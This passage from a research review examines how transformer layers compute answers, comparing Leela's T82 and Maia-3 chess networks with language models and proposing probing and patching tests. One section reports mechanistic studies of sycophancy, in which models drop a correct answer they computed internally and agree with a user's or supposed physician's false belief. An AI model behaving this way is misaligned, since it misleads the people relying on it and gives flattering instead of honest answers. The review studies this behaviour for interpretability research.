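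In most of the smaller models, accuracy began to rise at the same layer for short and long stories. In several of the largest, including Llama 3.1 8B and Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for short stories. Activation patching showed that models also began to move information between words earlier for longer stories, leaving more layers to combine it. Curth and colleagues call this limited evidence, and part of the patching result disappeared when they used stories with more varied relationships.

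Curth and colleagues also fine-tuned older models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on the task. When they changed only the attention layers, the models kept their general language ability and solved stories of all lengths at similar depths. The effect was clearer when they changed every parameter: longer stories took more layers, though the models lost their general language ability. These models also did worse on stories longer than any in training, perhaps because they had already learned to use all their layers and had none left for longer stories.

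### Four proposed stages

Csordás and colleagues divide a language model roughly in half. An earlier and more detailed proposal comes from Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, who deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The models kept 72% to 95% of their accuracy, unless the change involved the first layer or, in some models, the last. From this and other measurements they proposed four stages:

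- *Detokenization*: the first layers join fragments of text into words and names.
- *Feature engineering*: the model builds up information about the context but makes little progress towards a prediction.
- *Prediction ensembling*: from about the middle, many components each push the output towards plausible next words.
- *Residual sharpening*: the last layers remove leftover features and settle the final distribution.

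The evidence for the last two stages comes partly from counting two kinds of neurons in the feed-forward layers: prediction neurons, which strongly raise the logits of a few words, and suppression neurons, which strongly lower them. Prediction neurons appear around the middle of the model and are most common about 85% of the way through, after which suppression neurons outnumber them. Lad and colleagues warn that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, that several stages can overlap, and that averages over many words may hide what happens for particular kinds of words.

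Later work supports the first stage best. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) found the same two-step process for assembling words in twelve models from eight families. The process took between one and ten layers, depending mainly on how the model encodes word order. Later work also supports a change somewhere after the middle of the model. Curth and colleagues could decode family relationships with high probability from about two thirds of the way through every model. For multiple-choice questions, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that models identify the permitted options in the first half and select one in the second.

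The name "sharpening" is more doubtful, because in almost all the models that Curth and colleagues tested, the final layers spread probability out again after it had become concentrated. Lad and colleagues had already seen this in some models and suggested that suppression neurons can also reduce excessive confidence. The last layers might therefore concentrate probability or spread it out, depending on how confident the model already is.

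A stage that does sharpen would easily produce jumps. Suppose the correct word has a logit of 6 and 30 rivals have logits of 5 (invented numbers again). The correct word ranks first, but its probability is only 8%. If the last layer lowers every rival by 4, the probability rises to 83%. The log-odds also rise by 4, so this would count as a jump on either scale. The layer has computed that 30 words should go down, but it hasn't changed which word ranks first.

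Multiplying every logit by 5 has the same effect, since it also turns a gap of 1 into a gap of 5. The two operations differ when a rival has nearly the same logit as the correct word. Multiplication then leaves the two logits close together, whereas suppression can remove one of the words.

### Two facts in one pass

If late layers only refined the output, a language model would have to do all of its multi-step reasoning earlier. Researchers have looked for such reasoning with questions like "Who is the head of state of the country she is a citizen of?" The model has to find the country, called the *bridge entity*, before it can find the head of state, and it has to do both without writing out any intermediate steps.

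Language models are only moderately good at combining facts they know. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted questions by whether a model knew each fact separately. When Llama 3 8B knew every fact, it answered 59% of two-fact questions correctly, but only 41% of those with three or four. The older GPT-J fell from 44% with two facts to 19% with four.

*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) reports a similar rate of 51% to 55% for two facts in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Shi also located where the second step happens by replacing the state of the phrase describing the country, at one layer, with the state the same model has after reading the country's name. In Qwen 2.5 7B, replacing the state between layers 2 and 10 helped the model find the head of state. Replacing it in late layers failed, presumably because too few layers were left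 to use the information.

The second step keeps using the bridge entity for some layers after that. Shi blocked all attention to it from a given layer onwards and found the earliest such layer at which the model kept at least 90% of its correct answers. This was layer 24 of 28 in Qwen 2.5 7B and layer 18 of 32 in Llama 3 8B. The Llama result is consistent with the claim that information gathering ends near the middle, but the Qwen result isn't, so even in a language model the later layers may still be collecting an intermediate result.

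The strongest evidence comes from changing the intermediate result. Shi fine-tuned the models on false facts, such as a new nationality for a person. The models could then name the new country almost every time, but correctly answered only about 30% of the questions that depended on it. When Shi replaced the state of the bridge in Qwen 2.5 7B with the state for the new country, accuracy on a fill-in-the-blank version rose from 21–28% to about 55%. In models trained with a method that does write the new country into the bridge, putting the old country back reduced accuracy from just over 50% to 12–31%. So the answer changes with the intermediate result, as it does in the Sokoban networks. The work has a single author, and nobody seems to have replicated it yet.

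Two other studies found that intermediate results appear in earlier layers than the final answer, as expected. In the model studied in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), information about the bridge entity is available by layer 5, and the probability of the final answer rises only after that. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) trained models on longer chains and found that the models looked up one fact after another in successive layers. It also proved that this method needs more layers as the chains get longer.

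Liu and colleagues found a different order in ordinary pretrained models. To read a state, they copied it into a separate prompt and let the model continue the text. They then noted the first layer at which each entity appeared in the continuation. These are the averages for questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly.

| Facts in the chain | First bridge entity, read at the subject's name | Final answer, read at the last word of the question |
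|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.2 |

When a question requires two facts, the bridge (the intermediate answer) becomes readable before the final answer, as expected in a step-by-step calculation, but when it requires four, the final answer becomes readable before the first step. Liu and colleagues think that early layers recall many associated facts at once, including facts from the end of the chain, and that later layers select among them. Readings from such early layers are noisy, so an early reading of the answer may be little more than chance, even though Liu and colleagues checked the readings with two filters. Still, models that answer the longer questions correctly don't seem to always take the steps in order.

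These studies are more consistent than their titles suggest. Language models can combine two facts in a single pass, but they often fail to. They rely more on shortcuts when the chain of facts is longer, which would help explain why Csordás and colleagues found that depth did not increase with the number of facts.

### Correct answers that disappear late

Like T82, some language models drop correct answers in their last layers. In the best-known case, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave models a few examples with wrong labels before asking them to label a new one. According to the summary in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026), the middle layers computed the correct label, and attention heads in late layers then copied the wrong one from the examples.

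Sycophancy, where a model agrees with a user's false belief, seems only superficially similar. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, told seven models which wrong answer the user believed, and the models agreed 64% of the time on average. In Llama 3.1 8B, the user's answer pulled ahead between layers 16 and 19, but the correct answer had never been strongly favoured, so the opinion seems to have prevented it from emerging. Wang and colleagues also reduced or induced agreement by swapping states between prompts with and without the opinion. They did this at layer 32, the model's last, where the answer is almost finished, so the result is weak evidence of where the change begins.

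*A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports a sharper reversal in Google's Gemma 2 9B when a supposed board-certified physician suggests a wrong answer. The probability of the correct answer follows its normal course until layer 28 and then collapses, while the probability of the suggested answer rises sharply, much as that of the losing move Qc8 did in T82.

Pandey found attention heads that signal that a statement is false, both when the model is judging the statement and when it is agreeing with it. Switching these heads off in the small Gemma 2 2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81% and left factual accuracy almost unchanged. The model therefore had a signal against the false belief, but could still give an answer that agreed with it. The logit lens showed a mid-layer excess in this model but not in Llama 3.1 70B, so late reversals may be less common in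 large models, or harder to see with the lens.

Models sometimes lose accuracy in the later layers for reasons unrelated to the problem. Phi-4-Reasoning got up to half of the ten-step family stories right in its middle layers but only 10% at the end, where its top choice was often a blank line to be filled in. Curth and colleagues suspect that the model needed a different prompt format.

### How much of this applies to chess

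The last example could hardly happen in T82 or Maia-3, because they choose among a few dozen legal moves. A language model chooses among many thousands of word fragments. Besides content, it has to get spelling, grammar and format right, so some of the computation in its later layers must go into those, which have no equivalent in a chess network.

The finding that late layers hardly affect later words doesn't transfer to chess networks either. A language model reads from left to right, so the state of one word can influence only the words after it. In a chess network, every square can draw on every other square in each layer. The pass ends with a single choice of move, so there are no later words that could use an intermediate result.

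The difference in training matters even more. Language models learn to predict all kinds of text, much of it unpredictable, and they can write out intermediate steps when a problem is hard. T82 had to match the result of a search in one pass through 15 layers, without writing out any steps. In this respect it resembles the models that Csordás and colleagues trained from scratch on arithmetic and those that Curth and colleagues fully retrained on family stories. Both sets of models used more depth for harder problems. The Llama results therefore don't show that the second half of T82 does no multi-step work.

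Maia-3 is closer to a language model in this respect, because it predicts a distribution of human choices. Its late layers might well serve partly to refine that distribution. But it has only eight layers, and one of the important knight heads in the 23-million-parameter model is in the last layer, so refinement can't take up much of its depth.

Late sharpening could plausibly explain some of the jumps in T82, but not its gain in strength, which depends on changes in the top move. It fits the six solved puzzles, where the last layer raised the winning move by a similar amount in each. Even there, the last layer did more than multiply the logits. The queen sacrifice Qe8+ and the alternative gxf7+ were almost level before that layer, and multiplication would have left them close, but Qe8+ ended far ahead. This looks more like the effect of suppression neurons, although nobody has shown that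 T82 has any.

The two-fact questions support the late transfer explanation in a general way, by showing that a transformer can hold an intermediate result at one position before the answer is readable at another, and that later layers can then fetch that result. The head L12H12 does something comparable in the thirteenth of T82's fifteen layers, which is proportionally deeper than the point where Llama 3 8B stops needing the bridge entity. But chaining two facts is only weak evidence that a network can work out three moves, because the model looks up a country as a fact, while a mate on h4 depends on the opponent's forced reply.

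## Tests that can tell the explanations apart

More than one explanation still fits most late jumps in T82 and Maia-3, partly because researchers ran the experiments to answer other questions, such as whether T82 looks ahead at all. Five tests address the jump itself. The table gives each explanation's prediction for the Opera position, where mate happens on d8 but the output head scores Qb8+ using only the b3 and b8 squares.

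| Test | Multi-move calculation | Late transfer | Readout threshold | Tested so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plot log-odds instead of probability | The jump remains | The jump remains | The jump usually becomes a steadier climb | Six T82 puzzles, with mixed results; knight forks in Maia-3, where the raw logit still jumps |
| Train an output head for each layer | The jump stays at the same layer | The jump stays at the same layer | Qb8+ rises earlier or more gradually | No study found |
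| Patch d8 before and after the jump | d8 matters until the jump, but holds only the ingredients of the mate | d8 matters until the jump, and already holds the result | d8 stops mattering well before the jump | T82, but not together with the decoded curve |
| Cut the attention entries that feed the jump | The jump shrinks | The jump shrinks | The jump hardly changes | T82, on puzzles it fails; in Maia-3, only by removing whole heads |
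| Compare short and long solutions | Longer solutions jump later | The jump stays at the layer of the transfer, but the result reaches d8 later | Length itself makes no difference | No study found |

Log-odds and trained heads can reveal a readout effect, but they can't distinguish calculation from late transfer. Cutting attention can't distinguish them either, because a calculation at the jump would also need information from d8. The two explanations differ in whether the conclusion was already present at d8 before the jump, and testing that requires carefully matched positions.

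### A new output head for each layer

Even after probabilities are converted to log-odds, the curve can bend because the head multiplies two vectors that may both be growing. One remedy is to fix the origin vector of b3 at its value from the finished pass and combine it with the destination vector of b8 after each layer. Only the b8 vector then changes, so equal steps in it give roughly equal steps in the logit. This works better for the plain dot product of Monroe and colleagues than for T82's head, which has an extra nonlinear step.

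The logit lens can also miss a signal that points in a direction the final head doesn't read. To check for this, one can train a separate head for each layer ℓ and leave the network's own weights unchanged:

score(b3 → b8) = (A_ℓ h_b3) · (B_ℓ h_b8) / √d

Here h_b3 and h_b8 are the vectors of the two squares after layer ℓ, A_ℓ and B_ℓ are the trained matrices, and d is the number of entries in each vector they produce. If the trained head favours Qb8+ from layer 8 onwards but the plain lens does so only from layer 13, that would suggest the signal was already on b3 and b8 in a form the lens could not read. If both curves jump at layer 13, the final head's coordinates are not the reason for the jump. The trained head still reads only two squares per move, so it can't read a result stored on d8.

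For Maia-3, the heads can be trained to predict the move the human played. For T82, they can be trained to predict the share of visits each move gets in a search, which Sandmann and colleagues have already computed for thousands of puzzles. They should not be trained to predict the network's final output, because that would recreate the tuned lens's tendency to skip ahead. A limited search of preprints from 2025 onwards found no study that trains such heads on Leela or Maia-3.

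The main risk is that the head itself learns to play chess. For T82, two full 768 by 768 matrices contain about 1.2 million parameters, three times as many as Little Demon 2, the weak network used to help select the puzzles. Limiting each matrix to 32 rows, as Jenner and colleagues did for their probes, reduces this to about 49,000. Training the same head on the raw input and on a copy of the network with random weights would show how well it can perform without the features the network learned in training.

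A trained head might also learn general preferences, such as favouring queen checks on the back rank because they are often good. Sandmann and colleagues raise a similar problem about the constants in T82's normalisation steps. These may translate between the coordinates of different layers or encode what usually works in chess, and nobody has separated the two functions. Comparing the same move on two boards avoids much of this problem, because a fixed preference for Qb8+ adds the same amount to its score on both.

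### Patching and cutting around the jump

Patching becomes harder to interpret towards the end of the network. In most of Cruz's plots, the effect of patching squares outside the main line rose at the last layer, usually because of the square where T82 would move on the altered board. Copying that square's state into the original run brings in a high score for the altered board's best move, so softmax lowers the correct move's probability even if its logit hasn't changed. Patching experiments near the jump should therefore report the correct move's raw logit, or its gap to a third move that the patch doesn't affect.

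When cutting attention entries has only a small effect, that doesn't show the connection is unimportant. Lin and colleagues studied how the Leela network BT4 handles a position in which White can mate at once with Qxh7+, supported by a bishop on d3. They found three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, that carry information about the bishop's control of h7 from d3 to h7. Cutting the link in all three lowered the probability of the mating move only from 28.8% to 23.4%. They attribute the small drop to similar features spread over many layers.

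They then subtracted twice each feature's contribution, and the probability fell to 0.7%. Doubling the subtraction reverses the contribution instead of just removing it. The network may never produce such a state by itself, so some of the drop could come from general disruption rather than from losing the features. Setting attention entries to zero carries the same risk, though to a lesser degree.

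A better replacement is the corresponding value from a closely matched board. The mixture is still artificial, because one square's state comes from one board and the other 63 come from another, which never happens in a real position. But the network does produce each value in a normal pass.

### Five versions of the Opera position

The most informative comparison uses two positions with the same first move, where the follow-up works in only one. In the Opera position, this means leaving Qb8+ available, still with check, and spoiling Rd8. Moving the bishop from g5 to e3 does this, but it also frees e7 for the king, so Black has a second reply. Other edits are cleaner:

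| Position | Black's replies to Qb8+ | After Nxb8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, bishop on g5 | only Nxb8 | Rd8 is mate |
| Bishop on e3 | Nxb8 or Ke7 | the king can take a rook on d8 |
| Bishop on a3 | only Nxb8 | the king can take a rook on d8 |
| Rook on e1 | only Nxb8 | the rook can't reach d8 |
| Bishop on h4 | only Nxb8 | Rd8 is mate |

From a3, the bishop still guards e7 but no longer protects d8, so the line fails only at its last step. With the rook on e1, the bishop would protect a rook on d8, but White can't get one there. The position with the bishop on h4 is a control, because the same piece has moved but the mate still works. If an internal state differs as much between g5 and h4 as between g5 and a3, it probably tracks the bishop's location rather than the mate.

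A control like this matters because moving or removing one piece can change a network's choice for reasons unrelated to the one being tested. In the BT4 position, White also has a pawn on g2 that plays no part in the mate. When Lin and colleagues removed it, the probability of Qxh7+ rose from 28.8% to 91.7%. They traced this to how the network assessed White's defences. Someone who had removed the pawn for another purpose could easily have attributed the change to the mating attack.

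Moving the bishop may also change how much b8 draws on d8, even if the contents of d8 stay the same, because T82 and Maia-3 compute their attention weights partly from the whole board. One can check for this by copying the attention weights from the original run into the run on the edited board and seeing whether the two runs still differ.

Jenner and colleagues' program for altering positions already generates suitable edits. For paired positions, a chess engine would also have to confirm that the first move and the forced reply are unchanged and that only the follow-up fails. The program keeps only edits that change T82's final choice, so the outputs will always differ, and only the layer where the difference appears is informative.

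The test should also use the version of T82 that works without previous boards. Jenner and colleagues first gave the original version blank, repeated or invented histories. The output usually changed little, but in some positions it changed a lot, for reasons they could not identify.

### Does d8 hold the conclusion or only the ingredients?

Suppose the vector for d8 records that the bishop protects the square and that the rook can get there once the knight has moved, but not that Rd8 is mate. A linear probe could still separate the original position from the two spoiled ones by adding the values for these two facts and checking whether the total is high enough. So the usual precaution of using only linear probes doesn't rule out that the probe, rather than the model, is combining the facts here.

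A fourth board solves this problem. It has both changes, with the bishop on a3 and the rook on e1. If s is the score that a linear probe gives to the vector for d8, calculate

C = s(g5, d1) − s(a3, d1) − s(g5, e1) + s(a3, e1)

where the brackets give the squares of the bishop and the rook. If d8 holds only the two ingredients, and each adds 1 to the score, then C = 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. If d8 holds the conclusion that a rook there gives mate, only the original board scores 1, so C = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. Litman used the same subtraction to test whether Maia-3 treats a fork as more than two threats.

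C would not be exactly zero even if d8 held only ingredients, because softmax and normalisation mix signals nonlinearly. The same calculation on a network with random weights gives a rough idea of how large this effect is. An estimate of C from one set of boards would be far too noisy, so the test needs many puzzles, with the probe trained on some and C measured on the others.

### Predictions to write down in advance

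The researcher decodes the network after every attention and feed-forward step and records the layer at which C becomes clearly larger than in the random network, separately for d8, b8 and b3. The researcher also records the layer at which the logit lens gives Qb8+ higher log-odds on the boards where it works. Finally, the researcher copies the vector for d8, b8 or b3 from a spoiled board into the original run and measures how much the logit of Qb8+ falls.

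For T82, the predictions might look like this (the layer numbers are only examples):

- *Late transfer*: C is high on d8 by layer 10, and patching d8 there lowers the logit of Qb8+. On b8 and b3, and in the lens, the boards separate only from layer 12.
- *Multi-move calculation*: before layer 12, C stays near zero on every square. It rises between layers 12 and 14, together with the log-odds of Qb8+.
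- *Readout threshold*: C is high on b8 or b3 by layer 9, and patching that square already matters. The gap in log-odds between the boards then grows steadily, and only the probability jumps at layer 13.

If the lens separates the boards but C stays near zero on every square, including at the end, the result would fit none of these. T82 would then seem to choose Qb8+ by adding up favourable signs, such as an open file and a protected square, without representing the mate.

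Patching in the opposite direction would make a positive result more convincing. If the vector for d8 holds the conclusion, copying it from the original run into the run with the bishop on a3 should raise the probability T82 gives Qb8+, even though the move loses the queen there. Damage from patching can easily make a correct move less likely, but it rarely makes one particular losing move more likely.

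These dates are comparable only if the methods are about equally sensitive. A probe trained on thousands of positions may detect a much smaller difference than the lens can show, in which case the probe's date would always be the earliest. One could define each method's date as the layer at which it reaches, say, half its own maximum, and check whether the order stays the same with other cutoffs. Choosing the cutoffs before looking at the results also matters, because with three methods and three squares it would be easy to find an order that fits a favoured explanation.

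The Opera position should serve only as an illustration, since Maia-3 may have memorised it (T82 learned from self-play and has probably never seen it). If Maia-3 still strongly favours Qb8+ with the rook on e1, where the mate no longer works, it is probably responding to the familiar position and not to the mate. The main sample for Maia-3 should come from games played after July 2025, when its training data end.

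### From a location to a function

Knowing exactly when the computation happens would still not show what the responsible component computes. An attention entry from d8 to b8 might carry the conclusion that the rook gives mate, the fact that the bishop protects d8, or a general signal that the black king is in danger. Removing the entry would make Qb8+ less likely in all three cases, so this test can't distinguish them. The same ambiguity led Litman to mistake a general knight-move head for a fork detector.

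Finding out what a component computes requires predicting how it responds to new inputs, or inserting a specific false fact and predicting the consequences. Lin and colleagues took the second approach in the BT4 position. Black has a rook on f7 that doesn't defend h7, and the network has a feature that marks the squares such a rook covers along its rank. They copied this feature's activation from g7 to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there. The probability of Qxh7+ fell from 28.8% to 9.3%, and several later features related to an attack on h7 switched off. This result is much more specific than showing that removing a component lowers the move's probability.

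The feature's name is well supported, because 99.3% of its activations in a large sample matched the description. Other names are less certain. Lin and colleagues interpret one feature in layer 13 as marking squares where the player's queen or rook could give mate. Only 64.5% of its activations matched the rule they used to test this interpretation, and that rule identifies checks, not mates.

A probe may read a future move that has no influence on the move the network plays, as may be true of the opponent's replies in T82. The network might represent a reply for another purpose, since the same 15 layers also feed a value head and a head that predicts how many moves remain in the game. A coming mate is relevant to that prediction. A readable mate on d8 is therefore evidence about the choice of Qb8+ only if changing the network's representation of the mate changes the score of Qb8+.

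### Do longer solutions jump later?

If the layers at the jump calculate a line move by move, a longer line should need more layers, as it does in the small networks where researchers have traced the search process. A limited search of recent preprints found no study that relates solution length to the layer where the jump occurs in Leela or Maia-3. Litman's results on mates in one, two and three come closest, but they concern how far the important layers shift with the player's rating.

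In T82, L12H12 can carry information from the fifth move's square as well as the third's, so the longer line doesn't require a later layer to transfer this information. This is one hint in favor of late transfer, although the network may still need later layers to process the information.

Comparing short and long puzzles directly would be misleading because they also differ in other ways. They need to be matched on piece type, sacrifices and whether the line ends in mate, because each affects which attention heads matter. They also need to be matched on difficulty, which Lichess ratings measure poorly. The ratings depend on whether people solve the whole puzzle, so a long puzzle with the same rating as a short one probably has easier individual moves. A better measure is the probability that a weak network assigns to the puzzle's first move.

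Selection bias is harder to deal with. In Lin and colleagues' tests, BT4 solved 99.6% of mates in one, 97.0% of mates in two, 89.0% in three, 77.6% in four and 70.7% in five. A study of solved puzzles alone would therefore discard 29% of the mates in five but almost none of the mates in one. The discarded puzzles might be the ones that needed more layers than the network has, and leaving them out would hide the effect. Including the failures would help if the study also recorded whether the correct move's probability ever rises in them.

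The expected delay may be small as well. If each layer can join two partial lines, doubling the length requires only one extra layer, so the jump for a mate in four might come one layer later than for a mate in two. T82's late jumps already happen in its last three layers, which leaves little room for a delay. Decoding twice per layer would improve the resolution. Repeating the test on Leela networks with 10 layers would show whether long solutions fail sooner when there are fewer layers.

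Two positions from the same line can be closely matched. If White has a mate in three, playing the first move and Black's reply leaves a mate in two with most of the pieces on the same squares. T82 can then evaluate each position separately. White's first moves in the two positions may still involve different pieces, so the comparison should use only lines where the same type of piece makes both moves and where both moves are sacrifices or neither is.
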